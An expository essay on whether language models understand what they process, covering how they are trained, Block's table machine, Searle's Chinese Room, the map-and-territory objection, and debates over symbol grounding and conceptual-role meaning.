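# Whether language models understand: the map-and-territory objection and failures on unfamiliar problems

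## Language models and what "understanding" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. Such networks power ChatGPT and similar systems, which hold conversations, write programs and solve mathematics problems. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand any of what they read and write. A well-known argument against understanding compares text to a map and the world to the territory it describes. According to this argument, people who knew the world wrote the text, but the network learned only from the text, so it models people's descriptions and not the world itself. Critics often add that this is why language models fail on unfamiliar problems. Judging these claims requires knowing roughly how the networks learn and what people mean by "understand".

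### How a language model learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness": one common tokenizer splits it into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything by themselves. The network turns each one into a long list of numbers (a vector) and then, layer by layer, adjusts each vector in the light of the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. At the end the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next:

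$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

In words, this is the probability that a particular token appears in position *i*, given all the tokens before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example "To be or not to". Suppose, with invented figures, that a half-trained network gives "be" a probability of 0.60, and the training text continues with "be". The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, here −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. An algorithm then changes the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If "be" later gets 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05. To produce text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again.

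The training loss depends only on the text. It does not measure whether a sentence is true, or whether the network has ever had contact with the thing the sentence is about. Arguments that language models don't understand rely heavily on this.

Developers call this stage pretraining, and they run it on a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words. It yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train the network further on examples of requests with good responses, and then on human raters' judgements of its outputs. For reasoning models, they add training on problems, often ones with answers that a program can check, so that the network writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A foundation model is a large model that is trained broadly and then adapted to many tasks. Mitchell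 and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, treat the term as another name for large language models. Many of the most powerful ones now process images and sound too, so they are no longer trained only on text.

A language model's training objective does not settle whether the model can reason or understand, because a network could get good at predicting text by many different internal means. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from this objective that a model "only predicts tokens" and therefore cannot reason or understand. The inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores post-training, which optimizes the network for other things. Rejecting the inference does not show that language models understand.

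### Four accounts and two falling objects

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, suggest replacing the question "do machines understand?" with "does system *S* understand target *T*?" The target matters because a system could understand English syntax without understanding grief. The new question still leaves open what relation "understands" refers to, and they list several options without choosing one.

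The two core accounts of understanding are model-based and ability-based. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right kind of internal representations or algorithms. The most common candidate is a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world. Mitchell and Krakauer lean toward this account when they tie human understanding to concepts, meaning mental models that carry causal knowledge. On an ability-based account, understanding means being able to do things such as predict, solve problems, and say what would have happened if things had been different.

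Either account can add further requirements for understanding. One is the right causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. A different person, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. treats history as part of understanding. The other possible requirement is subjective experience. Mitchell and Krakauer report one such argument, that a language model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle.

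The accounts come apart in a small example. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, stores a finite list of measured falls and returns the matching entry. The second, EQUATION, computes

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so for times in the table it can be less accurate than the measurements. On one test LOOK-UP is right on 83% of inputs and EQUATION on 76%. Which of them understands falling objects better?

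On a model-based account, EQUATION is the system that understands, despite its lower score, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not.

The answer on an ability-based account depends on which ability counts. If it is scoring well on this test, LOOK-UP ranks higher. But suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If what matters is coping with new inputs, EQUATION ranks higher on this account too. The seven-point gap therefore depends as much on the choice of test items as on the programs, and a test with enough times missing from the table would reverse it.

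Requiring a causal history gives a more awkward result. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to objects that fell through air. LOOK-UP might therefore have some understanding of a narrow target, the falls in its table, but hardly of gravity. The example does not specify EQUATION's history. Chen and colleagues think its success is good evidence that measurements shaped it somehow, and that it could then arguably understand gravity. They find no ready way to separate the two programs by subjective experience.

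Two scientists could agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION and still disagree about which one understands, because they disagree about whether a test score *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* of it. On a model-based account, a benchmark can only be indirect evidence about a system's internals. Even on an ability-based account, researchers must infer a general ability from a finite set of answers, and performance can overstate or understate competence. Examining the internals may not settle the question either, because the right structure might be present but unused. A person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation does not understand it, even if a scan were to find the law encoded in their brain.

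### Block's machine

Testing on new inputs saves the ability-based account from LOOK-UP, but not from a look-up table that the philosopher Ned Block had already described. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against a refined version of the Turing test, on which intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block's counterexample relies on the number of possible hour-long typed conversations being finite, though enormous, because a person can type only so much in an hour. Imagine that a large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party responds sensibly, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in a machine. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner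 types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It will converse sensibly about anything for an hour. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Unlike LOOK-UP, this table has no gaps. No new input within the hour can make the machine fail, so a defender of a purely ability-based account must either accept that it understands or also consider its internal workings. Adding a requirement about causal history does not obviously help, since every line in the table comes from a person who did understand it.

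Block answered several objections. One was that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replied that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have its own intelligence, whereas a programmer thought of every pun his machine makes. Others might say that he was giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. People who discover the trick stop crediting the man with brilliant chess, but they don't change what they mean by "brilliant". Block's conclusion remains in dispute. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

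No one could build Block's machine. If the questioner had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, thirty turns would require 10<sup>90</sup> branches, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The argument still works as a point about concepts, but the machine's impossible size matters when comparing it with language models, which critics sometimes describe as giant look-up tables. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Block's machine. They memorize some training passages word for word, but their capacity for memorization is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they must be doing something other than retrieval. Block's argument does not address the harder question of whether this is anything better than blending memorized examples.

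### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's thought experiment is a year older and more sweeping. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a story described a man who was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, even though the story didn't include that detail.

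Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching symbols purely by their shapes, and he hands symbols back as the rules direct. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and call the symbols he hands back "answers". With practice and good rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing more than he has, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

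The most common response, the systems reply, grants that the man does not understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does, including the man, the rule book and the scratch paper. Searle replies that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders can reply that his head would then contain two subsystems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the English-speaking subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only which squiggle follows which. But his opponents deny that the second subsystem knows only this, and the man's report that he understands nothing is evidence about him, not about that subsystem. Searle fairly objects that their only reason to credit the subsystem with understanding is that it matches inputs and outputs.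 Neither side can make much more progress without an account of what understanding is.

The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he sends out move the arms, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes. He also notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, since the reply adds causal contact with the world. For anyone who accepts that understanding depends on causal history, that contact could be exactly what was missing.

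Others proposed that the program simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man turn the valves. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the form of the brain's activity without its causal powers. The "other minds" reply is that people judge one another's understanding only by behaviour, so they should judge computers the same way. Searle again distinguishes what understanding is from the evidence for it, and answers that the issue is what people attribute to one another, not how they know others have it. He doesn't object to the suggestion that future machines might have whatever causal powers brains have, since he thinks brains are machines. He claims only that nothing understands solely because it runs the right program.

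The room understands Chinese on a simple ability-based account. On a model-based account, the answer depends on whether the rule book is a bare list or encodes a rich model of restaurants and hamburgers. Searle allows his opponents any program they like, so he rejects the model-based account too, at least where the inner model is a matter of formal structure. He appeals instead to the causal powers of brains, and leaves the study of those powers to empirical science. Chen and colleagues suggest that the example is persuasive partly because a Chinese speaker's subjective experience of reading the story would be quite different from that of the man in the room.

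If Searle is right, no program understands by virtue of being a program, whether it learned from text, video or experience in a robot body. The map-and-territory objection is a separate argument about the limits of text in particular, and a person can reject either argument and still accept the other.

### Which system?

The systems reply is a disagreement about what to put in for *S*, and the same disagreement runs through ordinary talk about "the model". Chen and colleagues separate four things that someone might mean:

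- a base system, i.e. an architecture or technique in general, as in "do language models understand language?"
- a trained system, one particular network with its weights fixed
- an embedded system, which is a trained network with access to outside resources such as software tools, the internet or a person's hints
- a distributed system, in which the network and its resources (perhaps including the person) count together as the thing that understands

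Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to another. If a network solves logic problems when a person prompts it through the steps, the network may understand logic given some help, or it may be that only the network and the person together understand it, as one might say that a scientific community understands something no single member does. Similarly, a bare network's failure at long multiplication is weak evidence about what the same network can do with a calculator. Claims about the architecture are the most ambitious, because saying that language models *cannot* understand is a claim about every network anyone could train in this way, and a single exception would refute it. Commercial products make these distinctions harder to draw, because some of them route each request to one of several networks under a single name.

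### What researchers have said

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2022, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. Respondents judged the statement that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer attribute this split to all 480 people who completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues.

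Agreement rose 16 points to 67% for a model that also had access to images, sensor data or similar inputs, while a third of respondents still rejected the claim. The increase roughly measures how many respondents saw text itself as the obstacle.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so the even split may hide several different disagreements. This fits Mitchell and Krakauer's description of the two camps. Those who grant understanding mostly point to performance, while those who deny it point to missing mental models or missing experience of the world. To some extent, the camps are applying different accounts of understanding to the same systems. The figure is also a less reliable measure of opinion in the field because the survey overrepresented Americans, who were more likely to agree. In the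 United States 61% of respondents agreed, against 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the main professional association.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is a later survey of 303 researchers in several fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% called current systems intelligent. Given a list of criteria for intelligence and asked which ones current systems lack, 59% ticked reasoning and 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign of change since 2022. It may be one, but the questions differed. The earlier question was about what some text-only model could ever do, and this one was about existing products such as ChatGPT. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks current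 systems meet the criterion, since 47% left "embodiment" unticked even though ChatGPT has no body.

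## The map-and-territory objection and its premises

### Korzybski's map

The phrase "the map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War and developed a theory of language he called General Semantics. He presented the idea to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931 and returned to it in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a map scholar's essay from Mapping as Process, transcribes both passages.

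Korzybski used the example of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, which lie in that order from west to east. A map that shows them in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw has the wrong structure and would mislead travellers. By "structure" he meant relations, such as one city lying between two others. A correct map keeps these relations, so anyone who sees Dresden between Paris and Warsaw on the map can conclude that it lies between them on the ground.

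Korzybski wrote that "a map is not the territory it represents", but that a correct one "has a similar structure to the territory", which is why maps are useful. Popular versions of this famous sentence omit the similarity of structure. When the English professor S. I. Hayakawa restated the idea in 1939, he kept the point that maps are not territories and added that no map shows everything, but he left out the similarity.

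The missing half of Korzybski's sentence matters for language models because a world model is also defined by the structure it shares with the world. The full sentence gives no reason to think that a system with a map lacks a world model, so the objection has to be about what kind of map language models have or how they acquired it. There are also two maps to distinguish, the text in which writers describe the world and the network's model of that text.

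### What the critics say

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, made a version of the objection in a September 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that nothing could imitate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a world model. Sutton disagreed, saying "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people". In his view, a world model lets a system predict what will happen, but a language model can only predict what a person would say.

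These two predictions often coincide. A physicist would say that a dropped stone falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, and that is roughly how far it falls. A system that reliably predicted physicists' answers would be right about the stone too. Some text also records events directly, so predicting the next entry in a weather station's log means predicting what the instruments will measure. Sutton's distinction matters most where people are wrong, or where nobody has written anything.

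Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, reached a similar view through a puzzle in his own field, the study of cause and effect. His work implies that passive observation cannot show what an action would cause unless someone adds causal assumptions. Yet language models answer questions of this kind well. Pearl told Peterman in *Turing Award Winner* that they can do so because they take in "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me" rather than raw data. On smoking and cancer, for instance, they get articles by doctors who have already interpreted the patients' records. Pearl is more generous than Sutton here, since he accepts that some of the writers' causal knowledge reaches the network along with their biases. He calls the way the network summarizes that knowledge a mystery.

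*AI and the limits of language*, an essay published in the magazine *Noema* in August 2022, argues that language itself limits what language models can understand. Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that every way of representing things keeps some information and loses the rest. Language works well for describing distinct objects, their properties and their relations, but badly for irregular shapes or the movements needed to surf a wave. A musical score leaves out much of what a recording contains, and neither gives anyone the skill to play the piece. A picture can't express "Either Picasso or Twombly". People can communicate despite the limits of language because they share a great deal of nonverbal knowledge, which tells them that "the box was in the pen" is probably about a playpen. Browning and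 LeCun write that a machine trained only on text gets "a small part of human knowledge through a tiny bottleneck".

Browning and LeCun call the machine's understanding shallow but partly genuine, and compare it to that of students who repeat their professors' jargon. Because a puzzle has far more wrong answers than right ones, a network that regularly predicts the right ones must have picked up some skill. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that models had a memory of roughly a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. Current models handle book-length inputs and can do long division. These turned out to be limits of 2022 systems, so overcoming them does not refute the argument about language, but it does show the risk of blaming language for whatever a particular system gets wrong.

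LeCun now puts more weight on prediction. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss a definition on which a world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and returns the next state. In symbols,

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time *t*, $a_t$ is the action and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. Predicting text is easy by comparison, LeCun says, because there are finitely many words and a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. He repeated the contrast in Seoul in October 2026. According to a Chinese technology site, IT之家, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics but that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager learns to drive in a few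 hours, he added, and there is still no fully self-driving car.

This definition is stricter than Korzybski's, because a map by itself predicts nothing. A traveller who uses a map has a small world model in LeCun's sense, since she can work out that she will reach Dresden before Warsaw if she goes east from Paris.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers a person who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a language model that continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. The network does the same thing when it completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", even though that is a fact about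 a novel rather than the world. After post-training, the person is asking something only slightly different, namely which likely words the raters would approve of. Shanahan concludes that the bare network has no beliefs, because it has no access to a reality against which to check its words.

Shanahan's description of the question is accurate, but a more ordinary description can also be true. A teacher who asks for the capital of France is also, in a sense, asking which word will earn a mark, and the pupil may still answer because she knows about France. Inferring from Shanahan's description alone that the network has only word statistics would be the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. He partly avoids it by allowing that the network may contain unexpected mechanisms and denying only that they could be sensitive to truth.

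Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think it is a mistake to compare language models with minds at all. On their view, asking whether a model understands Warsaw is a bit like asking whether a public library does. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they group the models with writing, print, library catalogues and markets, which let people use information that other people gathered. A market price compresses a huge amount of detail about production into a number that buyers can act on without knowing the detail. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025) calls the models "a new form of information retrieval".

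Classifying large models as a way of passing on what people have found out doesn't by itself show that they don't understand it. A schoolteacher also passes on what other people found out, and she may understand it well. Farrell and colleagues therefore also need their claim that people perceive a changing world, build new models of it and revise them as evidence comes in, while large models do not. They see no reason in principle why a future artificial system couldn't do the same as people.

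### The argument and who needs which premise

These statements overlap enough to combine into one argument:

1. A language model learns only from what people wrote.
2. Text alone does not supply meaning or reference (the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for).
3. So the language model acquires a model of text, not of the world.
4. Understanding the world requires a model of the world.
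5. Therefore the language model does not understand the world.

None of these critics defends the whole argument. They all rely on something like (1), which fits a text-only base model better than it fits current systems that also learn from images and checked answers. Only Browning and LeCun argue for anything close to (2), and they make the weaker claim that text supplies too little. Shanahan explicitly takes no stand on meaning. Sutton goes from (1) to (3) without mentioning meaning. He argues that training teaches the network to agree with people and that events in the world never correct it. Pearl supports only a weaker version of (3), in which the network has a second-hand and biased model of the world. Shanahan would replace (4) with a requirement for *belief*, that a system be able to check its claims against something outside itself. Farrell and colleagues would replace it with the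 ability to build and revise models.

The argument is also ambiguous, because "a model of the world" can mean a model that shares the world's structure or a model that is about the world. A network could arrange its internal states for three cities in the right order even if nothing connected one of those states to Warsaw rather than to the third bead on a string.

On the structural meaning, premise (4) is plausible, since it amounts to a model-based account of understanding, but (3) does not follow from (1) and (2). Sentences such as "Dresden is east of Paris" and "Warsaw is east of Dresden" fix an order even if they do not give "Warsaw" a reference. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network picks up that order. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proves that if hidden concepts generate a text, then under certain conditions a network trained to predict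 the next token comes to represent approximately how probable those concepts are given the context. Sutton could accept the theorem, because the hidden concepts might just be the writers' ideas.

If "of the world" means "about the world", (3) does follow from (1) and a strong reading of (2). But (4) then means that understanding requires reference, which anyone with a purely structural account of understanding will reject. So a defender of the objection has to use one meaning throughout, and then needs either experimental evidence for (3) or a philosophical defence of (2) and (4).

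The conclusion also applies only to the empirical world, not to mathematics or logic. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, while the empirical world "has to be learned". He was therefore not troubled by the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that Patel had brought up. Shanahan makes a similar exception for logic. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever these words mean. So success in mathematics is weak evidence against the objection.

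### A reader who has never travelled

A woman who had never left her village in Portugal and knew Warsaw only from books could still name its river, explain how its people rebuilt the Old Town after the Second World War, and plan a walk from the castle to the university. If learning only from what people wrote ruled out understanding, she would understand nothing about Warsaw, and historians would understand nothing about ancient Rome.

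A defender will say that (1) is false of her. She learned about *Warsaw* from text, but she has seen rivers and walked down streets, so she can connect the words with things she knows. Browning and LeCun make a similar point about readers in general, citing research suggesting that a child's understanding of a passage depends mainly on what the child already knows about its topic. Sutton would add that learning from books is a late and minor part of learning. When Patel asked whether school was a kind of training data, Sutton called formal schooling an exception and described language as "a small veneer" on an intelligence that people share with other animals.

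This reply saves the argument by changing it. Premise (1) now has to mean that *everything* the system has learned came from text. The slogan about maps no longer supports the argument, because descriptions clearly can extend a reader's understanding to a city they have never visited, or to electrons, which nobody has seen. On this version, language models lack the experience that such a reader starts with. The argument then depends mostly on (2), read as the claim that a learner who starts with nothing but text can never connect it to anything, as in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story of an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable.

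The revised argument also leaves unclear how much experience is enough. If growing up in one village gives a person enough experience to understand whole libraries, then training on images, or in a robot, might give a model enough too. Sutton and LeCun both think models lack far more than a camera, but they need a separate argument for that. The students Browning and LeCun describe, who spout jargon without knowing what they are talking about, are a further difficulty because they have bodies and years of experience. Presumably their understanding is judged shallow because of what they can't do with it, and researchers can look for the same evidence in a machine.

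Shanahan would instead draw the line at the ability to check a belief and correct it. A person who thinks that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look it up, ask someone who knows or go there, and can change her mind if she is wrong. A bare network can't do any of this. But the woman in the village would do most of her checking in other books. If comparing texts counts as checking when she does it, it should probably count when a network with a search engine does it too. Shanahan accepts that talk of belief is more compelling for such a system, although he stresses how different it remains from a person who shares a world with other speakers. Chen and colleagues would call it an embedded system, and Shanahan's argument about the bare network does not cover those.

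### Perception is indirect too

People don't have the territory in their heads either. When light from a street strikes the retina, the brain receives a pattern of electrical pulses. If a system could model only the signals it receives, people would have models of nerve pulses but not of streets. A learner also doesn't always need to act on a thing to model it. LeCun himself gives the example of astronomers, who can't move a planet to see what happens but can still predict orbits. Predicting them became much simpler once astronomers treated the Earth as another planet orbiting the Sun.

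Text differs from what the eye receives because a writer who already understood the scene has chosen what to mention, and a reader cannot look around for what was left out. Shanahan argues that things in the world cause what people say about them, whereas a network trained on pictures and captions has learned only correlations and may produce the word "dog" because the picture contains a kennel. That is a real risk, but events in the world also cause text. Sentences about the rebuilding of Warsaw exist partly because the city was rebuilt. The causal chain passes through a writer, but a jury also learns about a crime through witnesses and can still understand what happened.

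So a learner does not need direct contact with a thing to understand it. Writing may still lose too much of the world, as Browning and LeCun hold, or a learner may have to act and be corrected by the results, as Sutton holds. Either claim could be true of some systems and not others, depending on what their developers trained them on and connected them to.

### Where the text runs out

Critics also infer from the objection that a network that only imitates what people say should fail on problems nobody has discussed. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. LeCun told Manyika that developers can train a model on common questions, but that there are always many rarer ones, on which a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

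A failure of this kind would fit the objection, but it would also fit other views. Farrell and colleagues derive their version of the forecast from the fact that developers build the models to reproduce patterns in the data well *on average*, and they apply it to models of images and video as well as text. Someone who rejects (2) and (4) entirely could make the same forecast.

It is also hard to say which problems the training text doesn't cover. Suppose writers have compared Paris with Dresden and Dresden with Warsaw, but never Paris with Warsaw. A system that can only repeat statements can't compare the last pair, but one that has captured the order of the cities can. In Shanahan's example, a network given "brink, brank" followed by "brunk", then "spliffy, splaffy" followed by "spluffy", will probably continue "crick, crack" with "cruck". Hardly anyone has written that series, but human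 writing is full of series that follow a single pattern. Shanahan thinks that completing patterns can solve reasoning problems that were not in the training data, though not reliably. A critic who predicts failure where no text guides the model should therefore specify beforehand how abstract the guidance can be, because otherwise almost any success could be attributed to some text that helped.

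## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

### Harnad's dictionary

Premise (2) of the map-and-territory objection, that text alone does not supply meaning or reference, predates today's language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one unfamiliar word, finds several more, looks those up too, and never reaches anything she understands. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone with no first language, but only difficult for someone who already speaks one. People have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, helped by what they know about the world. He called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem, because the learner has to connect symbols to something other than more symbols.

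Harnad's solution was to ground some words in the senses and let the rest get their meaning from those. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra the first time she sees one. *Symbol grounding and the origin of language* describes a core of this kind in dictionaries, made up of fairly concrete words that people learn early and from direct experience. So even on Harnad's view, a person can learn much of her vocabulary from language alone, as long as she learns some of it through her senses.

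A dictionary is a poor analogy for a language model's training data because it contains little besides definitions. Ordinary text also describes what happened, in what order, and how people responded. A learner might learn more from such text than from definitions alone.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that more text would not help. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language:

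$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

*E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. Listeners do this using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, and what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for instance, the listener has to work out that the photographer wants them to put a hand inside their coat.

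Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, although it may learn a useful reflection of it. They define meaning as a relation between form and things that are not form. On their account, the model cannot learn how form connects to those things, however much training data it has, because the data contain only form.

Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often answered similar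 messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that and A is satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no useful answer, but the bear eats A before she can discover the deception.

The story conflates two abilities, picking a coconut out of a pile of objects and giving useful advice in words. O clearly lacks the first, but it is less obvious that O must lack the second, which is the one the bear episode tests. Advice is text, and A can connect the word "stick" to the sticks in her hands by herself. An octopus that had intercepted a library of books about bears might help her a good deal without ever having seen a bear.

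Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", four of its five attempts gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They argued that this problem was beyond any pure language model, but larger models trained only on text soon learned to add small numbers. This matters because Bender and Koller counted arithmetic as an external world that language has to be interpreted into. A defender can reply that the later models have only become better at handling form, but then GPT-2's wrong answers were not evidence that it lacked meaning.

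Bender and Koller reply to the objection that O, the octopus in their thought experiment, could learn meaning from enough text. They argue that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But language models do more than retrieve what they have memorized. The dispute is over whether any of the regularities they learn amount to meaning.

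Two further thought experiments isolate the argument better. In one, a language model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. In the other, it gets a large body of English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link them, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and they say the reason is that the training data lack exactly what a system needs to learn meaning.

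They concede that a learner could get partial grounding from code on GitHub if it were equipped to interpret the unit tests there, which are short checks that a piece of code produces the expected result. They also discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If such systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Their argument covers only models trained purely on text, so it exempts systems that also train on, for example, photographs or labels that people have added to show the relations between sentences.

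Their evidence from child development is weaker. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Television pairs words with images, so the children who watched it had more than form and still did not learn. The studies suggest that children need interaction with people, but they provide little evidence about what a network could learn from trillions of words.

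Bender and three co-authors gave this view its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper largely about the costs and biases of ever-larger models. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to their meaning. The phrase restates the octopus argument's conclusion but adds no new support for it.

### Meaning as conceptual role

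Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful terms, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have no obvious referent. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to a kind of object. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and ants might use pheromones as stamps. All of these would count as stamps because, roughly, someone pays for them and attaches them to letters so that the letters get delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning is mostly its conceptual role, which is its place in a web of inferences and associations with other concepts.

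They mention an "aphid-sized accordion", which people can imagine although none exists. Harnad could accept this example, because the phrase gets its meaning from "aphid" and "accordion", much as "zebra" can get its meaning from "horse" and "stripes". The stamp is a better example, but it shows only that reference is not enough to fix a concept, and a concept might still need it.

Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts produced the text, just as people could build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also mention a mathematical result that the geometry of a dynamical system with many variables can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of one variable over time. Text could be a similar one-dimensional trace of thought. The analogy undermines the intuition that a limited record can never reveal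 what produced it, though it doesn't establish that text meets the conditions for such a reconstruction.

If they are right, conceptual roles are relations among a network's internal states, so researchers have to examine those states, rather than the training data, to tell what the network means. This directly challenges Bender and Koller, who try to settle the matter in advance from the training data.

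Conceptual-role theories face the problem of holism. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, then two people who disagree about anything to do with stamps have different concepts of a stamp, and it is unclear how they can be disagreeing about the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill accept that when credit cards changed the meaning of "payment", the meaning of "postage stamp" changed a little too. The natural answer is that concepts can be more or less similar. This helps the case for language models, since their concepts need only resemble human ones, but it gives no definite point at which the resemblance is close enough to count as sharing a meaning.

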